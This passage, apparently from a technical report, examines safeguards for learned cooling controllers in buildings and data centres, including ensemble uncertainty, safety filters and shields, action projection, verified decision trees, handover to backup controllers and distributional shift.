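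If the errors were normally distributed, the spread was about five times too small. The same correction would raise candidate A's spread in the example above from 0.3°F to 1.5°F, and A would fail the filter too. The correction for a chiller plant is probably smaller, because water temperature follows its setpoint fairly closely. A song's release year can be predicted only roughly from its sound, and the spread leaves out that kind of scatter. Water temperature has some scatter too, so if all ten networks predict 44.8°F and a lecture hall fills up unexpectedly, the water may still reach 45.3°F.

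The spread also doesn't reflect errors that the networks share. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) explains that networks that have converged to similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate. BCOOLER's ten networks all learn from the same records. If these records lead every network to ignore an action, as happened with the team's early models, the networks will all make similar, wrong predictions about its effect.

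Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, examine ensembles of this type. On a simple artificial problem, they compared ten networks trained on one dataset with networks trained on 20 freshly drawn datasets. The single-dataset ensemble underestimated how much the predictions could vary, because it captured only the effect of random starting weights and data order. For a cooling plant, such an ensemble would miss how much the predictions might have differed after a different month of weather. They recommend treating these estimates as a lower bound in safety-critical uses and checking separately for errors that the networks share.

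*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, in two idealised forms of training, the amount of disagreement between the networks depends on the training procedure, not on how much the data leave unknown. In the form closest to an ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset, doubling the size of the random starting weights would quadruple the variance between networks trained on the same data. By that argument, α = 1 has no fixed meaning, and engineers would have to set α by comparing past predictions with later sensor readings.

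In *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, Ding, An and colleagues (2024) used a simulated five-zone office to test whether disagreement among five networks, trained on three weeks of data, could flag temperature predictions that were off by more than 1°C. It flagged between 69 and 83 per cent of these errors in five of six combinations of city and season, but only 16 per cent in Pittsburgh in July. False alarms were also common. In New York in July, 63 per cent of the flagged predictions were within 1°C of the true value.

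Their own alternative, a Gaussian process, estimates its uncertainty from how closely a situation resembles those in the data. It caught at least 68 per cent of the large errors in all six tests, and nearly all of them in two. In Tucson in July, however, only 4 per cent of its alarms were correct, partly because it made few large errors there. Each false alarm can make a controller reject a good action.

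In the simulated office, Ding and colleagues found that 68 to 89 per cent of predictions with errors above 2°C directly followed another such prediction. Missed errors therefore matter more than they would if they were isolated. BCOOLER can correct a bad setting five minutes later, but a model that misjudges the plant will probably still be misjudging it then.

These results support using disagreement to rank candidate actions, so that the controller chooses the more familiar of two similar ones. They are much weaker evidence that μ + σ is the highest temperature the water is likely to reach. Luo and colleagues promise only that the limits hold if the predictions are correct, and they published no comparison of σ with the actual errors in their plants.

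### Why a search, and why 15 minutes

Many reinforcement-learning systems train a policy network that outputs an action directly, which needs one evaluation per decision instead of a million. But a search makes the limits easier to change. BCOOLER's networks predict the water temperature, and the program applies the 45°F limit only when it filters the candidate actions. If the facility manager lowers the limit to 44°F, the new value can apply from the next decision. A policy network trained with a penalty above 45°F would need retraining to learn the new limit.

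The search was also one reason the team trained on measured outcomes instead of using temporal-difference learning, which would have required a search for the best next action in every training example. A month of records contains about 10,000 examples, so searching 100,000 candidates for each would take a billion evaluations per pass through the data. Measured outcomes also make it simple to train a network on the highest temperature in a period, which is awkward to express as a sum of rewards.

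The team let rules decide the number of chillers, so it could keep the prediction horizon at 15 minutes. Predicting two hours ahead might have required different sensor inputs.

Because the prediction covers only 15 minutes, a controller can save energy over that period by letting the chilled water warm up a little and leaving the extra cooling for later. The temperature limit restricts this, but the prediction leaves out the energy needed later. It also leaves out any benefit from cooling the building ahead of a hot afternoon. An action that would break a limit after 20 minutes passes the filter, though the next decisions may still prevent the violation if some permitted action works quickly enough.

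The networks retrain every day on all the data collected up to then, including the results of the controller's own actions. The controller improves from day to day because it uses the updated predictions to choose its next actions. Frequent retraining also helps the networks keep up with changes in the plant.

If no candidate action remains, BCOOLER returns control to the existing controller. This can happen when two rules conflict or when the networks' predictions disagree for every option. Such disagreement may mean that the plant is in an unusual state, and the existing controller does not check its actions against the 24 observation constraints. Handing over prevents BCOOLER from taking an action that the learned model predicts to be risky, but the existing controller may then take the same action.

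Like MPC, BCOOLER chooses actions by predicting their results, but it compares single actions, whereas MPC plans a whole sequence. Trane has since moved closer to full MPC with a controller, announced in August 2026, that plans with a neural model of a building's thermal behaviour and can cool the building before electricity becomes expensive (Trane Technologies, 2026). The company reports savings of up to 19 per cent in early testing, slightly over 3 per cent better than its existing algorithms, with field trials still to come. Because this is the company's best early figure, it is weak evidence of how the method would compare with BCOOLER in the same plant.

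### Two sites, on alternating days

The two trials each lasted three months. The first took place at a university, where one chiller plant cools several buildings, and the second in a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The learned controller and the existing one alternated daily, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week within any two weeks. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each change, when the previous controller's settings still affected the plant. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by how much time the plant spent in those conditions.

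By this measure, BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex. The design is stronger than a comparison with the previous year or with a simulation, since both controllers ran the same equipment in the same months. Engineers had also tuned the existing controller while preparing the plants for the trials, which made it harder to beat. Luo and colleagues therefore expect larger savings in an average plant.

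The averaging could make the savings look larger than they were. Suppose a plant spends half its time at 200 kW in mild weather, where the learned controller saves 15 per cent, and half at 600 kW in hot weather, where it saves 5 per cent. Averaged by time, the saving is 10 per cent. But the controller saves 30 kW in each condition, out of an average of 400 kW, so energy use falls by only 7.5 per cent. The paper does not specify whether the team averaged percentages or kilowatts.

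BCOOLER saved most in cool weather at low load. It saved less in hot weather at high load, because most of the equipment then has to run near full capacity, which leaves little to optimise. Both trials took place in the season between warm and cool weather, and the published breakdown for one site covers 19 July to 1 November 2021. That breakdown suggests that a full summer would lower the average saving, although the team considers the conditions varied enough to expect similar performance all year. Neither trial included a winter, when a plant may rely on free cooling for weeks.

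Savings at one site grew during the trial. The networks gained more data in that time, but the team also fixed software faults, and autumn weather made larger savings possible. Any of these could explain the trend, so it is weak evidence that the controller kept improving through learning.

The trials also don't show how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from the rules around it. On BCOOLER's days, new hand-written rules set the number of chillers, so some of the 9 and 13 per cent may come from better rules. The team ran no ablations, which are runs with one component removed, to test this. Each would have needed months of alternating days to even out the weather. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) therefore counts the work as two live field experiments and not as a lasting, broad deployment.

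BCOOLER met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. The comparison includes limits that were at first too tight for either controller to meet. The published rates are averages over one of the two trials, so they do not show how large the violations were or how long they lasted. Luo and colleagues conclude that occupants were as comfortable as before, but they infer this from the limits and did not ask them.

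A comparable rate of violations is a good result for a controller that was also experimenting about 14 times a day. It is unknown how much the ensemble contributed, because the action constraints, the rules for the number of chillers and the engineers watching the plant also reduced the risk, and the team never ran BCOOLER without the margin σ to see whether violations became more frequent.

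## Fixed safeguards around the learned policy

BCOOLER's uncertainty margin is only as reliable as the networks that produce it. Other safeguards restrict the policy's commands, correct them, or remove its control of the plant, and they work even when the policy has learned badly. Google had added several of these safeguards to its own data-centre cooling before the trials with Trane.

### Google's data centres, from advice to control

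Google's system at first made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes an ensemble of neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits.

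In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent. This reduced the PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15 per cent, because the overhead also includes electrical losses. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15 per cent cut in overhead would save about 1.6 per cent of the building's total energy. The published evidence is a graph of one typical day of testing, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that other researchers criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

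The operators picked up new practices from the advice, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that following it took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could act without them. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, as Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads the sensors, chooses settings and sends them back to the site. Eight mechanisms protect the plant:

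| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the software has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks commands against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against the local system's own limits on site |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a violation |
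| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when AI control ends |
| Human override | Lets operators end AI control at any time |

Only the uncertainty estimate depends on what the networks have learned. The on-site check can catch a command corrupted by a software fault on the way from the cloud, but it can't detect a faulty thermometer if the cloud software relies on the same reading.

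Google also confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This crude protection helps against errors nobody foresaw, because it keeps the plant close to settings its operators know.

The reported improvement in electricity use per unit of cooling, compared with the period before AI control, grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more data, and the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. But their graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure for a system that had been in control for less than a year, so the mix of seasons behind the figure probably changed too. One operator said the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water. Without the old rules running in the same months for comparison,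 nobody outside Google can tell how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from the weather.

Neither of Google's two announcements uses the term reinforcement learning. Rawat leaves the system out of his confirmed cases because he finds no public primary source establishing that it is reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. But Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, present BCOOLER as reinforcement learning and call its algorithm similar to Google's. The difference is small in practice, since both terms fit software that predicts the results of many actions and picks the best. The main question is whether the software also improves its policy from the results of its own choices. The growing training set suggests that Google's system did, but doesn't prove it. Seven of the eight mechanisms would work the same way in either case.

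### Speed limits and shields

A safety filter is a layer between the policy and the equipment that blocks or changes unsafe commands. A supervisory controller, which only writes setpoints, gets part of this protection from the existing system. In the Trane trials, the building management system ran its own safety checks on each action and could modify it before passing it on. A controller that replaces a feedback loop has fewer existing safeguards between it and the equipment. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues stress that the requirements for handling constraints depend on where the controller sits in the control system.

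The simplest filter limits how fast a setting may change:

new setpoint = old setpoint + clip(request − old setpoint, −d, +d)

The clip function replaces any change larger than d with d. If d is 0.5°C every five minutes and the policy's output would raise the chilled water from 6 to 10°C, the plant moves to 6.5°C. BCOOLER capped the step size for each continuous setting, and the hotel system limits valve movement similarly.

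With a speed limit, the water takes 40 minutes to reach 10°C, and an operator may notice the problem or an alarm may go off before then. But if the policy keeps outputting 10°C, the water will eventually reach it. Returning to 6°C also takes 40 minutes under the same limit, so it is sensible to allow faster changes towards more cooling than towards less.

A shield calculates in advance which actions are too risky in each state and blocks them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates one in a small simulated grid where an agent must avoid lava. The software builds a model of the grid, computes the risk of every action in every state, and masks the unsafe actions at each step. Agents with a shield committed few violations. An agent without one reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety limit throughout training. This suggests that a cooling controller's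 safety should not be judged by its energy score.

A shield of this kind needs a list of all states, which is practical for some decisions in a cooling plant. If a plant can run zero to three chillers, and the state also records load in 20 bands and time since the last switch in 24 five-minute intervals, there are 1,920 combinations, and a computer can check them all. BCOOLER's 50 sensor readings, at only ten levels each, would give 10⁵⁰ combinations, which is too many to list.

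For larger problems, a filter can test each request as it arrives, using a backup controller. It simulates the requested action followed by the backup taking over, and approves the request only if the backup can still keep the plant within its limits. For example, it rejects a request to switch off a chiller if the load could exceed the capacity of the remaining machines before that chiller is allowed to restart. The test's reliability depends on the quality of the load forecast and the backup controller. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods of this kind.

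### The smallest correction

Blocking a request can be wasteful when a slightly smaller one would be safe. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) designed a layer that changes the request as little as possible to make it safe. They gave data-centre cooling as a motivating example because temperatures and pressures must stay below their thresholds at all times.

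The layer predicts a temperature one step ahead with a linear model:

next temperature ≈ T + g·a

T is the present temperature, a is the list of requested settings, and g holds the warming that each unit of each setting causes. A small neural network calculates g from the state, so the effect can differ between a quiet night and a busy afternoon. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer finds the closest action that meets it:

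λ = max(0, (T + g·a − C) / (g·g))

a* = a − λ·g

In geometry this is a projection, because it moves the request straight to the nearest point on the boundary of the safe region.

Suppose a server aisle is at 24.5°C with a limit of 25°C, and each unit of fan slowdown is predicted to warm it by 0.2°C. The policy outputs a slowdown of 4 units, which gives a predicted temperature of 25.3°C. This is 0.3°C over the limit, so λ is 0.3/0.2² = 7.5 and the layer subtracts 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 units. The fans slow by 2.5 units and the aisle should reach 25°C. But if each unit really warms the aisle by 0.3°C, it reaches 25.25°C, which is still over the limit. The layer has reduced the overshoot, since the full 4 units would have led to 25.7°C, but it can't guarantee that the aisle stays within the limit.

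Dalal and colleagues recommend setting the filter's limit below the real one. With a limit of 24.8°C, the filter would have allowed 1.5 units, and the aisle temperature would have reached only 24.95°C even with the stronger effect. This margin increases energy use on every day that the model is accurate.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks that involved steering a ball or a spaceship without touching the walls. It had no violations across ten runs of each task, while agents that only received a penalty near the walls kept hitting them. None of the tasks involved a cooling plant. For cooling, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites work that first copied an existing controller and then corrected its actions after the fact. This led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties in the reward did, and still saved substantial power.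 The review adds that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

Several properties of a real plant make the projection harder than the ball and the spaceship:

- The linear model has no separate term for warming that happens whatever the controller does, such as a rise in server load.
- The formula assumes that at most one limit is active. Faster fans cool an aisle but raise the air pressure, so when both are near their limits, correcting one can break the other.
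- One step may be too short. If the aisle is already at 26°C, the formula asks for fans 5 units faster. If they have only 2 units left, the aisle stays above its limit, and the time to act was several steps earlier.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) addresses the short-sightedness in robots by training a network to estimate safety several steps ahead, which makes the safeguard depend on learning again.

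The safety layer always depends to some extent on the data used to fit g. Dalal and colleagues trained their model on random actions. When they held one random action fixed through each run, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse. BCOOLER's early energy models also predicted well while ignoring the controls. Fitting g to a log from a building run under fixed rules could give it the wrong sign. If g implied that opening the chilled-water valve warms the room, the layer would close the valve as the room approached its temperature limit. Naug and colleagues plan to develop the guardrails for their liquid-cooling controller in the same simulator that trains it, so both could inherit the simulator's errors. A filter built from separate experiments on the plant would be a more independent check.

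### How a filter can hide a bad policy

In the server aisle, the projection reduces requests for 4, 10 or 40 units to 2.5. All three lead to the same temperature and the same reward, so the reward gives a policy trained behind the filter no incentive to request 4 rather than 40. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They write that when the filter is treated as part of the environment, the agent in effect learns an unsafe policy for a safeguarded environment.

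This matters when someone loosens the limit, bypasses the filter for maintenance, or moves the policy to another building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. In one test with a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot was perfectly safe and earned the maximum reward for staying healthy, but the backup controller had chosen every action, so the score contained no information about the learned policy.

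A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the correction. If the filter cuts requests for 40 units and 4 units to 2.5, the penalty for the first is 25 times the penalty for the second. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including tests on real quadrotor drones, in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none.

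Training a policy with the filter in place can also teach it to avoid triggering the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that robots learn tactics that cause fewer needless overrides. This works when an override disrupts the robot's plan, but in a cooling plant it may disrupt nothing. If energy use is lowest right at the temperature limit, a policy can rely on the filter all day without losing reward. Engineers therefore need to record how often the filter acts and how large its corrections are, because the number of temperature violations would be zero for both a good policy and a terrible one.

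The log also has to include the command that reached the equipment. If it pairs the requested 4 units with the 0.5°C of warming that the permitted 2.5 units caused, a model trained on it will learn an effect of 0.125°C per unit instead of 0.2°C. If the filter is later retrained on this log, it will underestimate the warming and let all 4 units through, and the aisle will reach 25.3°C.

### A certificate for eight zones

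Engineers can try to prove that a policy is safe before it runs, instead of correcting it during operation. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, published in August 2026, attempts this for a simulated eight-zone residential site in Morocco. The aim is to show forward invariance, meaning that if every zone is between 20 and 26°C now, all of them will still be in that band ten minutes later, whatever the weather and occupants do within stated bounds. If this holds at every step, the zones stay in the band indefinitely.

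The proof relies on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how much an output can change per unit of change in an input. If the constant is 3 and two inputs differ by 0.1, the outputs differ by at most 0.3. The researchers record what follows many states under the policy. For any new state they look for a recorded one nearby, and the constants limit how far the two outcomes can be apart. That distance is the buffer r:

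r = L_z·ε_z + L_o·ε_o + L_u·L_π·ε_x + L_w·ε_w

Each ε is a distance between the new situation and the nearest record, and each L is a sensitivity. The four terms cover the zone temperatures, the other readings, the policy's reaction and outside disturbances. They come to 0.372, 0.277, 0.332 and 0.016°C, a total of 0.997°C. If every recorded outcome lies at least that far inside the band, between 20.997 and 25.003°C, no nearby state can lead to a temperature outside the band.

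The band extends 3°C either side of its centre, and subtracting the buffer leaves the published safety margin of 2.003°C. This margin is half the width of the narrower band in which the recorded outcomes have to lie, not the distance that rooms stay from their limits. The evidence offered that the outcomes meet this condition is a year of simulated temperatures between 20 and 26°C, which is the wider band.

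The theorem is sound if its assumptions hold, but the data only partly support them. The method used to calculate the policy's constant gives a true upper bound. The building's constants, however, are the largest sensitivities found among pairs of simulated records, and a pair that nobody simulated could be more sensitive. The researchers also treat the largest gap between any record and its nearest neighbour as the furthest that any state can be from a record, but a state can be further away than that. In a log containing only the temperatures 21.00, 21.01, 24.00 and 24.01°C, every record has a neighbour 0.01°C away, while a room at 22.5°C is about 1.5°C from all of them.

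The two conditions also conflict. The records must cover the whole band from 20 to 26°C, but if all recorded outcomes are below 25.003°C, an ordinary run of the simulator will hardly ever start a step with the house at 25.9°C. The certificate is therefore best read as covering the conditions that the simulation visited, with idealised equipment, fixed daily occupancy and one site's typical weather.

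The paper's summary reports the certificate alongside large improvements, but these belong to different controllers:

| Controller | Energy saving against fixed rules | Time with any zone outside 20–26°C | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | – | 46.6% | No |
| SAC | 27.6% | 37.8% | No |
| PPO | 2.4% | 15.4% | No |
| PPO, retrained with 99% weight on comfort | Not reported | 0% | Yes |

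The controller that saved energy was outside the band more than a third of the time, so no valid proof could have certified it. The researchers found that certification needs a reward weighted towards comfort, because a policy that gives more weight to energy works closer to the limits and reacts more sharply. They did not report how much of the saving a certified controller would keep, which is the figure a building owner would most want.

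### A policy that engineers can check leaf by leaf

A neural network is hard to verify because its behaviour depends on thousands of weights. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, replace the network with a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is the room below 20°C?" that ends in a setpoint. They build the tree using a learned model of the building and a planning program that runs random trials in that model. The program can choose different setpoints for the same situation, so they run it repeatedly for each situation, keep its most frequent choice, and fit the tree to these choices.

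Each end point, or leaf, handles a definite range of temperatures, weather and occupancy. Software can go through all the leaves and check two rules:

- when a room is too warm, the setpoint must be below the room's temperature;
- when a room is too cold, the setpoint must be above it.

In a simulated five-zone building, the tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves and passed the check. The tree for Tucson had 1,646 leaves, and the check found 88 nodes that broke the rule for cold rooms. The software changed their setpoints to the middle of the comfort range. It would be much harder to repair a neural network this way without affecting its other decisions.

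The check may have a gap. The published algorithm examines only leaves whose whole range lies outside the comfort band. If the band starts at 20°C, the algorithm would miss a leaf that handles rooms from 19 to 21°C, although splitting the leaf at 20°C would easily fix this. The guarantee also covers only the policy's commands, so a room with a broken heater can stay cold even when the setpoint is correct.

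For rooms that are already comfortable, An and colleagues could only estimate the probability of staying comfortable. The learned model predicted that a room would still be comfortable one step later in 94.6 per cent of sampled cases in Pittsburgh and 95.1 per cent in Tucson. An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many, but a failure rate of 5 per cent per 15-minute step means about two failures in a ten-hour day.

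Verification didn't reduce performance here. Over a simulated January, the trees saved 150 kWh in Pittsburgh and 72 kWh in Tucson compared with the default controller, while the best earlier method saved 130 and 33. The reported 68 per cent improvement in savings is the average of the two cities' percentage gains, and most of it comes from Tucson, where the amounts were small. The two cities' combined savings rose by 37 per cent. The method has not yet run in a real building, and a chiller plant with twelve linked settings would need a far larger tree than a thermostat does.

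### Handing control back

When the other protections fail, the existing controller takes over. In the Trane trials, it ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. The existing controller resumed automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or produced no action. Luo and colleagues or Trane could also end AI control whenever they were uncomfortable with a recommendation. Afterwards, a person at Trane had to flip the switch again to restore AI control.

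A handover has to come early enough for the backup to work. If a server aisle is warming by 0.2°C a minute and another chiller needs ten minutes to deliver cold water, the handover must happen 2°C below the limit. Waiting until the plant breaks a limit is acceptable when a shop gets slightly warm, but not when servers are near their maximum temperature. Dalal and colleagues describe a more cautious arrangement, in which a conservative controller takes over in borderline situations and keeps control until the plant is well away from its limits. The gap between the thresholds for taking over and handing back stops the controllers from swapping every few minutes. Trane's manual switch also prevents this, but savings are lost until someone is available to operate it.

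Switching from the learned controller back to the existing rules can itself disturb the plant. If the controller has been supplying water at 9°C and the rules use a setpoint of 6°C, an immediate switch would push the running chiller to full load and might start a second one that the building doesn't need. Lowering the setpoint by half a degree every five minutes avoids this but takes half an hour, which is too slow if overheating caused the switch. A designer therefore needs a gradual transfer for a lost connection and a fast one for an emergency.

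When a controller replaces a PID loop, the idle loop's integral term keeps accumulating temperature error that the loop can't correct, so the valve can jump when the loop regains control. If the term opens the valve by 10 percentage points per degree-hour, an error of 1°C over six hours adds 60 points. The usual fix is to keep adjusting the integral term so that the idle loop's output matches the current command.

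The backup also needs a safe state to aim for. For data centres, *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) suggests running the fans and the water flow very high, which is expensive but generally keeps the cold air below its temperature limit. This works for routine trouble but not for a major equipment failure, and it depends on the plant responding correctly. At the Amazon site in Tokyo, the cooling should have gone to maximum, but in a small part of the data centre it shut down instead.

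The last safeguard is a human operator, and Gamble and Gao give operators final authority over any AI action. Operators can make mistakes too, as when they mishandled the cooling towers at CyrusOne's data centre. They also get less practice as automation improves. Google's operators had wanted to stop vetting and entering settings, but that work also kept them familiar with how the plant responds. Operators who take over only in emergencies have to run the plant when its behaviour is least familiar to them.

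Neither Google nor the Trane team reported how often people intervened or how well they coped. In the Trane trials, the existing controller ran the plant every other day, which happened to give any fault in the old rules, or in the handover to them, a chance to show up within two days. A permanent installation has no such test unless the owner schedules regular days under the old rules, with staff at the controls for some of them. The plant would lose the learned controller's energy savings on those days.

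## When conditions leave the training range

Distributional shift occurs when a controller operates in conditions that differ from those in its training data. In a building, the shift can be in the weather and load, the plant's response to commands, the sensor readings, or the plant's operating mode. Each type of shift needs its own safeguard, because a method that detects record heat can miss a change in a thermometer's calibration.

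### What can change

A heatwave can bring outdoor temperatures outside the recorded range. Values within their recorded ranges can also occur in a new combination. Suppose an office's log contains days of up to 35°C and loads from 100 to 800 tons, but every hot day was also a busy one. On a hot public holiday when the office is empty, the temperature and the load are both within their recorded ranges, so checking each sensor's range separately would not detect the new combination.

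A plant's dynamics have changed when the same command in the same conditions has a different effect. Luo and colleagues describe how chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months to years as scale, biofilm, dust and corrosion build up on their heat exchangers. Cleaning the exchangers improves efficiency at once. If fouling cuts a 500 kW chiller to 450 kW, a policy that still relies on one chiller at a load of 480 kW leaves 30 kW of heat in the water. New servers also change the dynamics. In an example from *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), going from 10 to 15 servers per rack raises a data centre's heat load from 700 to 900 kW, while the cooling equipment and its controls stay the same. Software updates can have a similar effect. During the Trane trials, engineers made several changes to the program that turned BCOOLER's settings into equipment commands.

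Sensor readings drift slowly, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. The plant stays the same, but a reading of 45°F no longer means the same water temperature.

Switching to free cooling changes which settings matter and what they do. With its compressor running, a chiller can make 6°C water while the tower supplies water at 20°C. In free cooling the tower water does the cooling directly, so 20°C tower water cannot cool anything below 20°C. A policy trained only on summer data has no examples of free cooling.

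### A recalibrated sensor

At one of the Trane sites, BCOOLER had learned to set chillers to 47°F, because their own sensors read 2°F above the master sensor, to which the 45°F limit applied. A chiller adjusts its output until its own sensor matches the setpoint. If that sensor reads b degrees above the master sensor, then

temperature at the master sensor = setpoint − b

With b = 2, a setpoint of 47°F gives 45°F at the master sensor. If a technician then recalibrates the chiller's sensor so that b = 0, the same setpoint gives 47°F, which is 2°F over the limit, until the controller adapts. This is an inference from the published figures. Luo and colleagues show chiller readings that jumped after a recalibration, but they do not report such a violation.

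BCOOLER's uncertainty margin might not prevent the violation. All ten networks learned from records with the old offset, and settings near 47°F were common in those records. For a setpoint of 46.8°F, they might predict 44.8 ± 0.1°F, which passes the filter, while the water reaches 46.8°F, an error twenty times the spread.

How long the error lasts depends on the networks' inputs. If these include both sensors, the networks soon receive two readings near 47°F, a combination missing from the records, and their predictions may change or start to disagree. Otherwise the error persists until retraining, and adding one new day of data to 30 old ones would only reduce the learned offset from 2°F to about 1.9°F. The existing controller would take over sooner if the tolerated violation were less than 2°F.

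The old fixed setpoint of 45°F would have been safer here. Before the recalibration it produced water at 43°F, which was colder than necessary, and afterwards it would have produced water at 45°F, the limit. The fixed setpoint had an accidental margin of 2°F, and BCOOLER saved energy by removing that margin.

### Tests in unfamiliar weather

Most experiments on distributional shift change only the weather, since this only requires giving the simulator a different weather file. *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021) trained a controller for a large office on one pass through April to June in Rome, then ran it for a working week in July in eight other climates. Compared with rule-based control, it cut energy costs by 5.5 per cent in Shanxi, China, and 4.1 per cent in Miami, and it did better in Cairo than in Rome.

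The results are encouraging, but five days per climate is a short test. The researchers also resized the cooling equipment for each location to suit the local weather. In a real heatwave, the equipment is still sized for milder conditions, and a controller may have to choose what to do when there is not enough cooling.

Rewards from different climates are also hard to compare. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), every agent scored lower in a hot climate than in a cool one. According to the paper, a reward of −0.4 in hot weather could be as good as −0.2 in cool weather, because cooling that building takes more energy than heating it. Agents trained in different climates differed by only hundredths of a point on average. A fairer test compares each transferred agent with one trained for the local climate, in the same weather.

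*Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) trains an agent by searching, within realistic limits, for weather in which the agent is uncertain. It then tests the agent on 120 recorded weather patterns from across the United States and on five extreme environments. A lucky result is less likely in a test of this size than in one covering one or two cities, but the test still covers only weather.

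*ADAPT* tries to make the building model itself transferable. The model predicts how room temperatures would develop if the controller kept its last action, and a separate policy uses this forecast to judge new actions. During training, a penalty discourages forecasts that violate a heat balance. One of the terms in that balance is the heat entering from outdoors:

heat from outdoors = k·(outdoor temperature − room temperature), with k ≥ 0

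If 100 W flows in at a temperature difference of 5 degrees, the heat-balance equation gives 200 W at 10 degrees, even if the training data never included such a hot day. In simulated transfers between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona, *ADAPT* reports only a marginal loss of performance. Its main figures, 7.3 per cent less energy and 30.2 per cent less discomfort than the best alternative, come from familiar conditions, not from these transfers. The heat balance helps less when the building or its equipment changes, because training fixes k and the other coefficients, and a fouled coil or new windows would make them wrong.

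### Recognising an unfamiliar state

Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because a well-run building rarely enters unusual states. Ding and colleagues trained an ensemble on about 3.4 years of data from their simulated office under its default controller. The average error in predicted room temperature was 0.29°C, but in rooms above 32°C, which were rare in the data, errors consistently exceeded 1°C. In another test, 2.1 per cent of predictions were still off by more than 2°C after training on 1,200 days of data.

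Their own system, CLUE, first published in 2023, uses a Gaussian process instead of an ensemble and hands over to the existing controller when its predictions are too uncertain. An engineer first sets the largest acceptable prediction error, such as 0.5°C. CLUE then uses past predictions to find the uncertainty level that best separates errors above that limit from smaller ones. In operation, it generates many possible plans and discards those whose first step has a prediction uncertainty above that level. If none remains, the existing controller chooses the action.

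In simulations of three US cities, CLUE had 12 per cent fewer comfort violations than an earlier ensemble-based controller, with similar energy use. On one January day, for example, the controller without the safeguard predicted that a room would cool more slowly than it did and turned the heating off too early. It then underestimated how much heat the room needed to recover, and the room was uncomfortable for 135 minutes. With the safeguard, the existing controller took over for only two decisions that afternoon, which kept the room at temperatures in the training range and prevented the discomfort.

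The existing controller made 26 of the 85 decisions examined on that day, about 30 per cent. A strict threshold therefore gives up some of the savings. In Pittsburgh, tightening it cut the violation rate by about a seventh and raised energy use only slightly, from roughly 1,124 to 1,134 kWh. These tests show how well CLUE handles rare states of a familiar building, but they did not include changes to the building, such as fouled equipment or faulty sensors.

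### What uncertainty estimates miss

The formula for a Gaussian process's uncertainty explains why such changes are harder to detect:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)·K⁻¹·k(X, x)

Here x combines the current readings with a proposed action, and X is the set of readings and actions in the training data. The function k measures how similar two situations are, and K holds the similarities among the recorded situations. The formula does not include the recorded outcomes, so once the engineers have set k, the uncertainty depends only on how close x is to the data.

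Suppose the training data contain only one hour, with an outdoor temperature of 30°C, and the similarity of two hours whose temperatures differ by d degrees is exp(−d²/8). The model's uncertainty, σ, is 47 per cent of its maximum at 31°C and almost 100 per cent at 36°C, so a heatwave would raise an alarm. If the outdoor temperature is again 30°C but the chiller has lost a tenth of its capacity, σ is zero even though the prediction is wrong.

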